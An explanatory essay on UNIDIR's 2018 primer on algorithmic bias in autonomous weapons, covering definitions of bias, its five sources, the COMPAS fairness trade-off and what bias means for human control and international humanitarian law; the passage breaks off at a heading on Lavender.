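# UNIDIR's 2018 Primer on Algorithmic Bias and Autonomous Weapons

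## What the primer is and what it means by bias

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It selects targets using algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that a computer follows. Many of these algorithms learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In August 2018 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a twelve-page primer. It introduces diplomats to one problem with such software and is written for readers without technical training.

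UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva and funded by governments and donor foundations. It makes no rules, and the views in the primer are UNIDIR's alone. One place where states might eventually agree on rules for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In December 2016, the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term used in the Geneva talks (United Nations, 2017). The group first met in November 2017. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In November 2026, the parties agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*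 (2026).

### Where the paper came from

The primer grew out of a lunchtime side event on bias in machine learning, which UNIDIR held at UN Headquarters in New York on 5 October 2017, less than six weeks before the GGE first met. The invitation, UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), lists two speakers. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge-fund analyst who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, was to explain what algorithmic bias is and why it matters. David Danks, a professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, was to cover the issues specific to autonomous weapons. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the GGE, was the respondent, and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR moderated. One of the questions on the invitation was "Is all bias bad?", and the primer concluded ten months later that not all bias is.

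Germany sponsored the project behind the event. No author's name appears on the paper, and UNIDIR attributes it to its Security and Technology Programme. The acknowledgements thank Danks and Emily LaRosa "in particular" for their input, along with Vignard, John Borrie and Heather Roff. How much each of them wrote is unknown, but the primer's definition of bias and its list of five sources of bias closely follow *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, a conference paper by Danks and London (2017).

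UNIDIR's publications list dates the primer to 22 August 2018. It was the ninth in a series on autonomous weapons; a general primer on artificial intelligence had come out that March. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the GGE's second session of the year ran from 27 to 31 August, so delegates had five days, including a weekend, to read the primer beforehand.

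UNIDIR expected that readers might not see what bias has to do with missiles, since many people associate the word with racial or economic injustice. It gave two reasons for focusing on bias. The first was to counter the belief that "technology is neutral". People design systems for their own purposes, so the systems reflect their designers' values and choices, and people can choose differently. The second was that researchers had studied biased algorithms closely in civilian life, and their work helps explain why an algorithm reaches the decisions it does. Understanding this can help people improve the system, limit the damage or conclude that the risk is too great to allow.

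The second reason rests on an analogy between weapons and civilian systems. UNIDIR noted that little had been written about bias in weapons. It took its documented cases from lending, criminal justice and similar fields, and its weapons examples are hypothetical. It argued that the algorithms in a weapon are not fundamentally different from those in a bank. That is reasonable as far as the mathematics goes, but the primer contains no measurement of bias in any actual weapon.

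### Deviation from a standard

The primer uses "bias" throughout to mean "deviation from a standard", without presuming that the deviation is good or bad. Danks and London describe this as an older and more neutral sense of the word. In this sense, calling an algorithm biased is incomplete without saying which standard it deviates from.

UNIDIR distinguishes several kinds of standard but relies mainly on three. Statistical bias is deviation from a statistical standard, such as how often an event really occurs. For estimates, statisticians define bias exactly, as the average of the estimate over many samples minus the true value. If one in ten borrowers defaults and a method of estimation gives, on average, 14 per cent, its bias is plus four percentage points. Moral bias is deviation from established moral norms. Legal bias is deviation from a legal rule, such as a ban on using an applicant's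 race in a lending decision. Moral and legal bias can't be calculated by a similar subtraction, so someone has to state the norm and then judge whether the output departs from it.

Read literally, the primer's definition of bias as "deviation from a standard" would include a one-off mistake. In textbook statistics, bias is persistent error in one direction, so a method can make large errors without being biased if those errors cancel out. The primer's examples all concern patterns, so the definition makes most sense if read as "systematic deviation from a standard".

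In lending, the same prediction can be unbiased by one standard and biased by another. A bank trains an algorithm on past loans to predict who will default. Two schoolteachers apply with the same salary, length of service and credit score, but they live at different addresses, and address often correlates with race. To use invented figures, suppose that 6 per cent of past borrowers in the first teacher's district defaulted and 10 per cent in the second's, and that the districts are the same size. An algorithm that uses addresses predicts 6 and 10 per cent. This matches the records, so it is unbiased by the statistical standard, but it marks down the second teacher for living among people of a particular race. An algorithm that ignores addresses predicts 8 per cent for both teachers, which treats them alike but is off by two percentage points in each district. As long as the records differ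 in this way, no adjustment satisfies both standards. This is why UNIDIR says that some type of bias is often inevitable with loans and that developers and users must choose which.

Even the claim that the bank's algorithm is statistically unbiased deserves some suspicion. UNIDIR points out that a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. An algorithm that keeps rejecting applicants from one district therefore prevents the bank from collecting data that might have corrected it. In such a case, "statistically unbiased" means that the algorithm matches the bank's records, which doesn't guarantee that it correctly predicts who would repay.

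### The 40-kilogram test

In the primer's most contestable example, an employer uses an algorithm to choose warehouse workers in order to keep managers' prejudices out of hiring. The algorithm hires more men than women. UNIDIR warns against concluding from the ratio alone that the algorithm is morally biased. If the algorithm considers only what the job requires, such as the ability to lift 40 kilograms, it is "presumably unbiased", and the unequal result reflects how often men and women meet the requirement.

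The warning is sound, because a ratio only makes a comparison with one standard, the make-up of the applicant pool, and can't settle whether a difference is morally wrong. Danks and London make the same point with American occupational figures, in which women were 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population. They argue that whether either deviation is morally wrong depends on a well-defined moral standard and on further facts about how the gap came about.

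But the primer's verdict on the warehouse goes further than its definition allows. It tests the algorithm against only one moral norm, that a decision should use only relevant information, and treats the result as conclusive. Under another norm, which many people hold and much discrimination law includes, a requirement that shuts out one group must also be necessary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 60 of the men and 15 of the women can lift 40 kilograms. Hiring at random from those who qualify gives a workforce that is 80 per cent male. If the heaviest box weighs only 25 kilograms, which 90 of the men and 60 of the women can lift, setting the threshold there reduces the figure to 60 per cent. The fault lies with whoever set the threshold at 40 kilograms, not with the algorithm, and an inspection of the algorithm that took the requirement as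 given would not find it.

UNIDIR partly recognises this, adding that the measures themselves must be free of bias. Its example is college entrance exams, where applicants from poor families may score lower because they had less tutoring, not less ability. A college might then add bonus points to their scores, a deliberate statistical bias that offsets a moral one. Earlier, the primer says a hiring algorithm points to a moral problem if it "unnecessarily" favours men. Together, these points support a better verdict on the warehouse example, that there is no moral bias if the measure is fair and the job truly needs what it measures. The example does not show that a system is fair whenever it looks only at relevant facts, though a hurried delegate might take that simpler lesson from it.

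The same problem exists in targeting. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine a system whose designers treated the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status. Migrant workers may use such cards heavily. Like the warehouse algorithm, the system uses only a feature that somebody judged relevant, but it would expose these civilians to attack because nobody checked that judgement.

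### Whether a neutral word helps

Most people who complain of bias mean that something is unfair. A definition that leaves out unfairness could help diplomats think more clearly, or it could make an injustice sound like a calibration error.

Danks and London argue for the first. They say that the term is used in public debate for problems with different causes and remedies, which leaves it with little meaning. They call a bare accusation of bias "uninformative" because it doesn't specify which norm the system departs from, how far, or whether the departure matters, all things considered. They also give a military example where bias is plainly welcome. Engineers might fit an autonomous weapon with an "ethical governor", a module that stops it firing at perceived enemy fighters near a historical site under UNESCO protection. The weapon's decisions are then skewed compared with those of the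 same weapon without the module. A delegate who thinks that all bias is bad by definition must either call that skew something else or object to the module.

The neutral sense of bias also covers faults that have nothing to do with social groups but may be just as deadly as racist ones. UNIDIR mentions that a weapon's perception could degrade merely because the soil where it operates differs from that where its developers trained it.

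*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), favors the value-laden definition instead. Blanchard and Bruun attribute the disagreement to motive, since people who use the neutral definition mostly want systems that work reliably, while people who use the value-laden one are worried about discrimination. They find from government statements that the states raising the subject are also worried about discrimination. So they suggest that policymakers define bias in military AI as systemically skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class, and that may perpetuate or worsen harmful or discriminatory outcomes.

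Their reading of the states is mostly persuasive, though one of their examples is ambiguous. The US Department of Defense has promised to minimise "unintended bias", a phrase that allows for intended bias and so fits the neutral usage. Blanchard and Bruun report that delegates have argued over whether bias is wanted or unwanted, intended or unintended. These distinctions make sense under the neutral definition, but under the value-laden one "unwanted bias" is nearly redundant, and using the phrase suggests that some unfairness is acceptable.

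A deeper objection than the one about usage is that the primer's neutral definition leaves out the cause of bias. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) describes a woman of colour near a military fortification whom an AI system might fail to recognise as human. In the primer's vocabulary, her case is a deviation in recognition rates. That is accurate, but many critics think it matters most that such failures are no accident and result from whom a society has habitually overlooked. Writers who call bias "systemic" are making this causal claim. The neutral definition is compatible with it, and UNIDIR itself says that policing practices are "baked into" the data behind software that predicts reoffending. However, a delegate could use the definition correctly for years without having to take a view on the claim.

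A third usage mixes the two. *The issue of bias* (Colijn and Podar, 2024), a paper for the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, defines bias as any flaw that makes a statistical estimate differ from the true value. The word "flaw" expresses disapproval, but the test is purely statistical. By that test, the lending algorithm that uses addresses would be free of bias if its predictions came true, and the college's bonus points would be a flaw. Neither result seems to be what campaigners against discrimination want.

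The two main definitions of bias are similar. Blanchard and Bruun's is the primer's with the standard specified, namely that a system should not behave differently towards people of different race, gender or class without justification. The primer's definition is more useful for working out what is wrong with a particular system, because the critic has to name the standard. It would work poorly in a treaty or a political declaration if drafters left the standard out, because nobody could keep a promise to eliminate bias in the neutral sense, and such a promise would rule out the ethical governor as well as the racist classifier.

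The hard part is choosing the standard against which to judge bias. The primer's definition has a weakness that its academic source lacks, because it refers to "established" moral norms where Danks and London refer only to "a moral norm". A weapon that faithfully follows an unjust established norm therefore has no moral bias in UNIDIR's sense. There is also no single set of established norms. UNIDIR concedes that societies differ widely in their values and that one party might find an algorithm negatively biased where another would not. Blanchard and Bruun face the same difficulty, since their definition depends on the word "unjustifiably", and any one of the 128 governments in the CCW can refuse to accept the others' idea of a justification.

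## The five sources of bias

UNIDIR sorts algorithmic bias by where it enters a system. Three of the five sources are technical: the examples an algorithm learns from, the information it uses, and how it processes that information. The other two are human, since people may use a system outside the setting it was made for or misread its output. UNIDIR took the list from Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, keeping the headings and the order. It added most of the weapons examples, because that paper was mainly about self-driving cars and health care.

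UNIDIR also left out one of their subtler points, that developers may skew training data on purpose. An algorithm that learns to allocate health care from past patterns will tend to preserve those patterns, so its developers might train it on the distribution they want instead of the actual one.

### Training data and focus

Training data bias arises when the examples a system learned from do not match the setting its developers intend it for. A learning algorithm adjusts itself until its outputs fit its examples, and it will use any feature that helps, whether or not that feature is meaningful elsewhere. UNIDIR gives the civilian example of a self-driving car trained in one place but meant for varied terrain and weather. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026), a paper on AI in weapons, reports that the vast majority of self-driving car development and deployment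 has taken place in San Francisco.

Weapons developers have a harder time because they often cannot collect data on the people and places their system will encounter. UNIDIR's example of unfamiliar soil illustrates this mismatch between training data and conditions of use. The fault would be hard to notice because the system works well wherever its developers test it, and few developers publish their training data.

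In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured something close to the soil example in radar images. Shaya trained a neural network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can map the ground at night and through cloud. The vehicles in the training images stood on sandstone or bare soil. The network identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in images of those scenes held back from training, but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes (random guessing would identify 2.5 per cent).

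To find out how much the background mattered, Shaya trained further networks on images with either the vehicle or its surroundings blanked out. A network given only the surroundings identified 75.6 per cent of the vehicles in the familiar scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new ones. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, better than the one trained on full images, which had learned to use the background as a clue that misled it in new places. But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, so it accounts for little of the drop. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced these images, notes that buildings and trees in the harder scenes also hide vehicles and clutter the radar return. The best of the ten methods it compared reached 33.6 per cent in those scenes.

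Neither paper tested a weapon, but Shaya ran the same check on MSTAR, an older public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Even with the vehicle blanked out, a network identified it correctly in 73.3 per cent of the images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

More varied data is the obvious remedy, but UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes high-quality, diverse real-world data as scarce. When the total is fixed, more variety also means fewer images of each kind. Shaya found that spreading the same number of images over more viewing angles did not help a network at an angle it had never seen. Covering an angle for only some vehicle types could even make things worse. In one test, thirty vehicle types had training images from a steep angle and ten did not. At that angle, the network misidentified 89.5 per cent of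 the images of those ten as one of the other thirty. A weapon with such a gap would name the wrong vehicle without reporting that it was unsure.

Focus bias arises when an algorithm uses information it should not use. UNIDIR's deliberately silly example is deciding whether to release a prisoner by asking whether they like jam on their toast. The serious cases involve legally protected information, such as a loan applicant's race. UNIDIR says that focus bias deserves particular attention in weapons, but gives no weapons example. One example would be the system Bruun and Bo imagined, which treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status.

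Danks and London raise a harder case, in which a legitimate trait predicts job performance but nobody can measure it, and gender happens to correlate with it. They leave open whether an employer's algorithm may use gender as a stand-in. The question matters for targeting because a sensor can seldom observe that someone is a fighter and has to rely on things that tend to go with being one.

### Processing, and biases that cancel out

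Processing bias comes from the algorithm's own way of transforming data, including its built-in assumptions. It is often deliberate. The primer mentions the "bias-variance trade-off" as the reason but does not explain it. For a prediction of a numerical quantity, the standard formula is:

**mean squared error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias here means statistical bias. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the method had learned from a different sample. Noise is randomness in the outcome that no method can remove. A developer can therefore accept some bias and still reduce the total error if the variance falls by more than the bias adds.

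An invented example shows how. One in ten lorries on a road is military, and an algorithm has to estimate that share from ten sightings. If it simply reports the share among the ten, it has no bias, but its variance is 90 (in squared percentage points). Now let it assume beforehand that the share is 20 per cent, and average that assumption with what it sees. Its typical answer becomes 15 per cent, a bias of 5 points, or 25 when squared. The variance falls to 22.5, because the sightings count for half as much. The total is 47.5, little more than half the original error, even though the assumption was wrong by a factor of two. Had the algorithm assumed 50 per cent, though, the total would be 422.5, nearly five times worse than assuming nothing. (Noise is the same in all three cases, so it drops out of the comparison.)

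Similarly, in UNIDIR's weapons example, a classifier with too few training samples may have to assume base rates, meaning how common each kind of object or person is. UNIDIR warns that if such assumptions about the environment or the adversary are wrong, the weapon will probably show significant bias even if its data are accurate and its users well trained. Danks and London put more weight on the benefits. Both are right, because under the formula, whether an assumption helps or harms depends on how far it is from the truth and how much data there is to correct it. Developers may find it hard to judge either in war.

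One bias can also offset another. If half the training images show desert but only a tenth of the missions will be there, developers can give each desert image less weight. The algorithm then departs from its training data to better match the missions. This requires knowing the size of the mismatch, which UNIDIR says developers rarely know in full.

The squared-error formula reflects a choice to treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, though for a weapon one may be worse than the other. Developers express such priorities in a "loss function", the score that the algorithm is trained to minimise. UNIDIR rightly describes this as a way of passing on values, but does not say which of the five sources the loss function belongs to.

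### Transfer context and interpretation

Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the setting it was made for. A self-driving car built for the United States would do badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. UNIDIR's weapons example is a system that works on open terrain but that a commander deploys in a densely populated city. Commanders ought to know what setting a weapon was made for and keep to it. But armed forces have often used weapons in places and against targets the designers did not have in mind, and UNIDIR expects the risk to grow where command structures weaken.

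Transfer context bias differs from training data bias in what the developers intended. The car's failure in London is training data bias if they meant it for the whole world, but transfer context bias if they meant it only for America. Danks and London admit that there is "a fine line" between the two. The distinction determines whether suspicion falls on the developer or the commander, yet it depends on a description of intended use that the developer may have written. A developer can therefore describe the use so narrowly that failures caused by gaps in its own data are classed as someone else's misuse.

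Interpretation bias arises when the user, who may be a person or another computer, misinterprets an output. UNIDIR imagines a monitoring system that receives a score for how uncertain somebody's identity is and treats it as the probability that the person is a terrorist. In its weapons example, a commander wrongly believes that a system distinguishes friendly ships from enemy ones, when it actually fires on any ship that crosses a set boundary. To the commander, the system seems to behave bizarrely, firing on friendly ships that cross the boundary and ignoring hostile ones that wait just outside it.

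UNIDIR concedes that this is perhaps better described as a failure by the user. Danks and London are less ready to blame users, since developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every situation. Their view is better for weapons, because if the console marked every intruding ship with an unexplained red symbol, its designers would share the blame.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Suppose a commander understands that a system only detects ships crossing a boundary. The system reports a crossing, a lookout says the ship is still outside, and the commander believes the system without checking. The commander understood the output, so explaining it again wouldn't help. The commander needs time to check and a habit of doing so.

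Safeguards can make automation bias worse. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) warn in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the redundancy that engineers add to reduce risk may undermine an operator's oversight. An organisation's rules can also cause excessive deference, even without misplaced trust. UNIDIR notes that lenders often discourage their staff from overruling the loan algorithm, or even forbid it.

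### The recidivism case

The primer's most complicated civilian case concerns software that predicts recidivism, or whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated one such tool, Northpointe's COMPAS. It compared the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014 with their criminal records over the next two years. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk.

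The errors differed by race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data for 6,150 black and white defendants. Among those with no recorded reoffence, the tool had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as high risk, against 23 per cent of white ones. Among those who reoffended, it had rated black defendants as low risk roughly half as often as white ones. Some critics thought the cut-off for high risk was too low, but a large gap remained when Chouldechova raised it to 7.

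Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. Among the defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, about the same proportion of each race went on to reoffend, so a high score meant the same thing whoever received it. Chouldechova confirmed this too, and showed that the two findings are connected by an identity:

**FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)**

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool rates low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it rates high risk.

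The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags p(1−FNR)N reoffenders. There are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who did not reoffend gives the FPR.

In the Broward data, the base rate, p, was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The PPV for white defendants was 59.1 per cent, and the identity gives them an FNR of about 47 per cent. If both groups had this PPV and FNR, the difference in base rates alone would produce an FPR of 23 per cent for white defendants and 38 per cent for black defendants. Northpointe's and ProPublica's standards therefore cannot both hold while the base rates differ, unless the tool predicts perfectly.

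Each way of trading one standard against the other has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPV equal would mean missing around 70 per cent of black reoffenders. Another option is to let the PPV differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be preferable, but it makes the decision depend on race, which is focus bias where the law forbids using race.

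UNIDIR cites Chouldechova's paper without stating this result, which would have strengthened the primer's argument. The primer describes a "forced choice" between statistical and legal standards, as in the bank's decision whether to use addresses. Chouldechova's result shows that two reasonable statistical standards of fairness can also conflict with each other. This would also apply to weapons. If a classifier's alarms are equally reliable in two districts but fighters are more common in one, civilians in that district must face more false alarms unless the system misses more of the fighters there.

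UNIDIR traces the bias in the recidivism case to two sources, training data and interpretation. The algorithms learned from records such as past contacts with the police, who watch some groups more closely than others. Courts and parole boards then took the score as the likelihood of committing another crime, when it predicted the likelihood of being arrested for one.

This diagnosis also weakens Northpointe's defence. If the records reflect policing as well as crime, the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent may too, and equal PPVs show only that a high score predicts a recorded reoffence equally well for both races. Chouldechova raises the same doubt about the whole exercise. She notes that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the latest figures then available.

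The primer describes the size of the effect less carefully, saying that two people alike in essentially everything but race could receive scores at opposite ends of the scale. That may be true of particular pairs, but the average difference is smaller. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and 1.72 times higher after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

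### One error with several sources

UNIDIR's remark about base rates raises a problem for its list. A hypothetical classifier flags 95 per cent of the targets it sees (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 per cent of everybody else (its specificity). It scans 10,000 people in each of two places.

| Share of people who are targets | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
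| 10 per cent | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 68 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16 per cent |

The classifier's measured performance is the same in both places. But in the second, about five of every six people it flags are not targets, because there are so many more people it could wrongly flag.

Suppose users expected 68 per cent of the people the system flagged to be targets, but only 16 per cent were, because it was used in a second location where targets were rarer. If the developers intended the system for the second location but trained and tuned it on data in which one person in ten was a target, the error is training data bias. If they had too little data and built in an assumed base rate of 10 per cent, it is processing bias. If they designed the system for the first location and a commander moved it to the second, it is transfer context bias. If an operator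 reads "95 per cent accurate" as a 95 per cent chance that a flagged person is a target, that is interpretation bias, and it would mislead the operator even in the first location, where the chance is 68 per cent. Focus bias is the only one of the five that doesn't obviously apply.

Several of these descriptions can be true at once, so the categories overlap. Danks and London call the sources "clearly not mutually exclusive" and do not claim that the list is complete. UNIDIR says that biases can "feed into one another", which suggests separate faults that interact, whereas here there may be a single fault with four descriptions. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a system than as a way of assigning each failure to one cause. Each description points to a different remedy, such as new data, a better assumption, a limit on deployment or a clearer display, and a system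 may need more than one.

The list also barely covers what happens to data once a weapon is in use. UNIDIR returned to the subject in May 2021 with *Known Unknowns*, a study by its researcher Arthur Holland Michel. He explains that autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used in their development, and that war makes such data hard to collect. Spazian and colleagues list the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development and deployment. Only the last fits neatly into the primer's scheme. Smoke could block the camera of a well-trained system in exactly the setting it was made for.

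Enemies will deliberately supply some of the false data. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the study, describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label on an apple and an object-recognition algorithm mistook it for an iPod. The primer's five sources of bias do not include an opponent who studies a system in order to mislead it, though the primer briefly raises the question of whether a battlefield has a stable context to train for.

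Holland Michel's main argument is that developers can be sure an autonomous system will fail without knowing how. He calls such failures "known unknowns", and UNIDIR (2021) quoted him as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Some failures, however, are foreseeable. Anyone who knew the base rates could have predicted the 16 per cent in the table, and Shaya's blanking test exposed the network's reliance on background before anyone used it in a new setting. In both cases, though, somebody had to suspect the particular problem and have the data to look for it.

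## What bias means for targeting and the laws of war

UNIDIR's main worry about bias in weapons concerns human control. By 2018 a growing number of governments in the Geneva talks accepted that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons. They put it in different ways: a human "in" or "on" the loop, or "meaningful human control". UNIDIR looked for what these phrases share and built an argument on it:

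1. People control a weapon only if they can predict what it will do, and so endorse it in advance, or can step in when it goes wrong.
2. Bias has many sources and enters at many stages, so accurate prediction "is unlikely to be possible in all cases".
3. The weapon will therefore sometimes surprise its users.
4. Surprising behaviour calls into question what control they had over it.

UNIDIR accepts that people can control an autonomous weapon either by predicting its behavior or by intervening, but it gives reasons to doubt only prediction. Its claim that some cases will escape prediction is weak, because the same is true of artillery and of a young soldier with a rifle. Its conclusion is also modest, since it says control is in doubt rather than lost.

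The threat to control comes from undetected bias, because commanders can anticipate a bias that testers have measured. If testers find that a weapon confuses lorries with launchers in woodland, its commander can keep it out of woodland. UNIDIR remarks that the only way to remove all bias might be to use a random number generator with no preferences, but nobody could predict what a weapon that ran on one would do.

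UNIDIR answers this in its discussion of training data, not in the passage on control. It says such bias can stay hidden until there has been "a substantial accumulation of harms". In an invented test, a system meets 1,000 civilians, ten of them in wheelchairs. It recognises 980 of the other 990, but only five of the ten in wheelchairs. Its overall score is 98.5 per cent, against 99 per cent without this weakness, so a tester who looked only at the total would hardly notice.

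A supervisor could instead intervene, if the weapon is slow enough, the radio link holds and the supervisor sees the mistake coming. UNIDIR doubts at least that the link will hold, since its primer ends by asking whether safeguards would survive a loss of communication. Bruun and Bo conclude that users of an AI-enabled autonomous weapon may be unable to check its outputs once it is active, so they have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where and against what they use it. This still requires prediction, but of an easier kind, because the commander doesn't have to foresee each decision, only choose places where a wrong one would do little harm, such as an area with clearly identifiable military equipment and no civilians. This answers UNIDIR's argument well, but it means giving up attacks on people altogether.

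### Humans are biased too

Defenders of autonomous weapons say that soldiers are frightened, angry and prejudiced, and that a machine might judge more fairly. UNIDIR mentions this view in a footnote. In another footnote, it concedes that keeping people in the loop is not a fail-safe because they have their own biases, though it says they also have common sense and understand context better than machines.

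Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, answers that AI amplifies human bias. Acheson's *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) argues that small groups of coders, under even smaller groups of decision-makers, build their ideas about society into the software. Bruun and Bo add that speed, scale and opacity leave users less time to spot a mistake. Neither they nor Acheson offer error rates for soldiers and machines doing the same task, and the machines' defenders in the primer's footnote don't either. Amplification is still worth taking seriously, because a prejudiced sentry endangers people at one checkpoint, while software installed at a hundred checkpoints repeats the same mistake at all of them. Sharing one program also helps the defenders' case a little, because it is easier to correct than a hundred sentries,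 provided engineers know what to correct.

Acheson also warns that bias may be deliberate. In American "signature strikes", drone crews attacked people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they were, and programmers could write such patterns into a weapon. That weapon might behave exactly as its makers predicted, and so pass UNIDIR's test of control, but its attacks could still be unlawful.

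### The rules the primer leaves out

The primer has very little on the law and does not work through the rules on targeting. UNIDIR wrote that some unanticipated behaviour "could threaten or violate international humanitarian law in particular contexts", and that this might be a serious legal violation, depending on the behaviour and possibly its outcome.

Since UNIDIR's 2018 primer, lawyers have examined what bias means for the laws of war. International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare, according to *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The most detailed treatment of bias is SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. Bruun and Bo published it in August 2025 after five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons.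 They use "bias" in the value-laden sense.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Bias makes this hardest where the enemy wears no uniform and the system has to identify fighters by their behaviour. Men out hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, may look like an armed group. People with sensory or psychosocial impairments may look hostile because they shout or fail to respond. The workshop also considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, whose makers had trained it to hold fire when people raised their arms. Several participants objected that gestures of surrender vary between cultures. IHL forbids attacks on anyone who has surrendered, and most agreed that an autonomous weapon unable to recognise local signs of surrender could not lawfully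 be used to attack people.

Experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be. Some of those SIPRI consulted held that very general profiles are incompatible with the individual assessment required by the principle of distinction, while others held that the law gives armies wide discretion. SIPRI rejects any criterion that is unreasonable and produces foreseeable, systematic errors.

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must presume that they are. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), a legal and technical analysis of Israeli software, argues that scoring a whole population for suspicion creates the opposite presumption. Bias can also hide the doubt that should trigger the rule, because a system may be wrong without reporting any uncertainty. The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends, but there would be plenty of doubt even at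 the better location in the earlier base-rate example, where 68 per cent of alarms were right.

Attackers must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify a target and taking constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI argues that this duty also applies when a system is being designed, and that relying only on data from Western media, for instance, could therefore be negligent.

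Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can distort this judgement by leaving civilians out of the count. If it counts 12 people in a building where 20 live, the commander weighs the military advantage against too low a number. A tool that infers people's presence from phone activity will miss those without phones. One that relies on pre-war data may miss changes in the population. SIPRI reports, for example, that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in conflict. Data that the Israeli army put online, apparently by mistake, divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that Human Rights Watch found consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data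 for.

The rule closest to the everyday idea of bias is the ban on adverse distinction, which prohibits unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex. SIPRI, borrowing from human rights law, asks whether people in a similar situation fare worse because of such a characteristic without an objective and reasonable justification. The ban certainly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but it is unsettled whether it also covers targeting. A system that overlooks a small minority might understate the expected deaths in each strike by only one or two, too few to make any single attack disproportionate, yet that minority could bear most of the extra deaths over a whole campaign. Because proportionality is assessed separately for each attack, a ban on adverse distinction could cover a pattern of harm that the proportionality rule misses.

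### Unlawful, or only inaccurate

No IHL treaty rule mentions bias, and bias in the primer's neutral sense is often lawful. SIPRI gives the example of a weapon programmed to look for one type of enemy tank. Even a harmful bias is not automatically a violation. According to SIPRI, much depends on whether somebody foresaw it or should have.

Suppose a targeting system mistakes hunters for fighters. If the army's tests had revealed the fault and a commander used the system in hunting country anyway, that commander failed to take feasible precautions. If nobody ran a test that they could easily have run, negligence may be enough for a breach, since the duty doesn't depend on intent. If the developers tested carefully with the best data they could get and still missed the fault, the first deaths may be a terrible error but not a breach. Once the army receives reports of those deaths, it can no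 longer call the fault unforeseeable.

A legal test based on what people knew or should have known fits badly with UNIDIR's point about hidden bias, because the people a system harms before anyone notices the pattern may have suffered no legal wrong. The words "should have" reduce this problem, since without them an army would benefit from not checking for bias. But governments have not said how much checking the law requires, and SIPRI recommends that they do.

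Using looser terms for existing legal duties could weaken them. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, warns that terms such as "bias mitigation" may not match the established standards of humanitarian and human rights law. An army that halved its rate of wrong identifications could fairly claim to have mitigated bias, but it might still have failed to do everything feasible to verify a particular target.

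### Lavender

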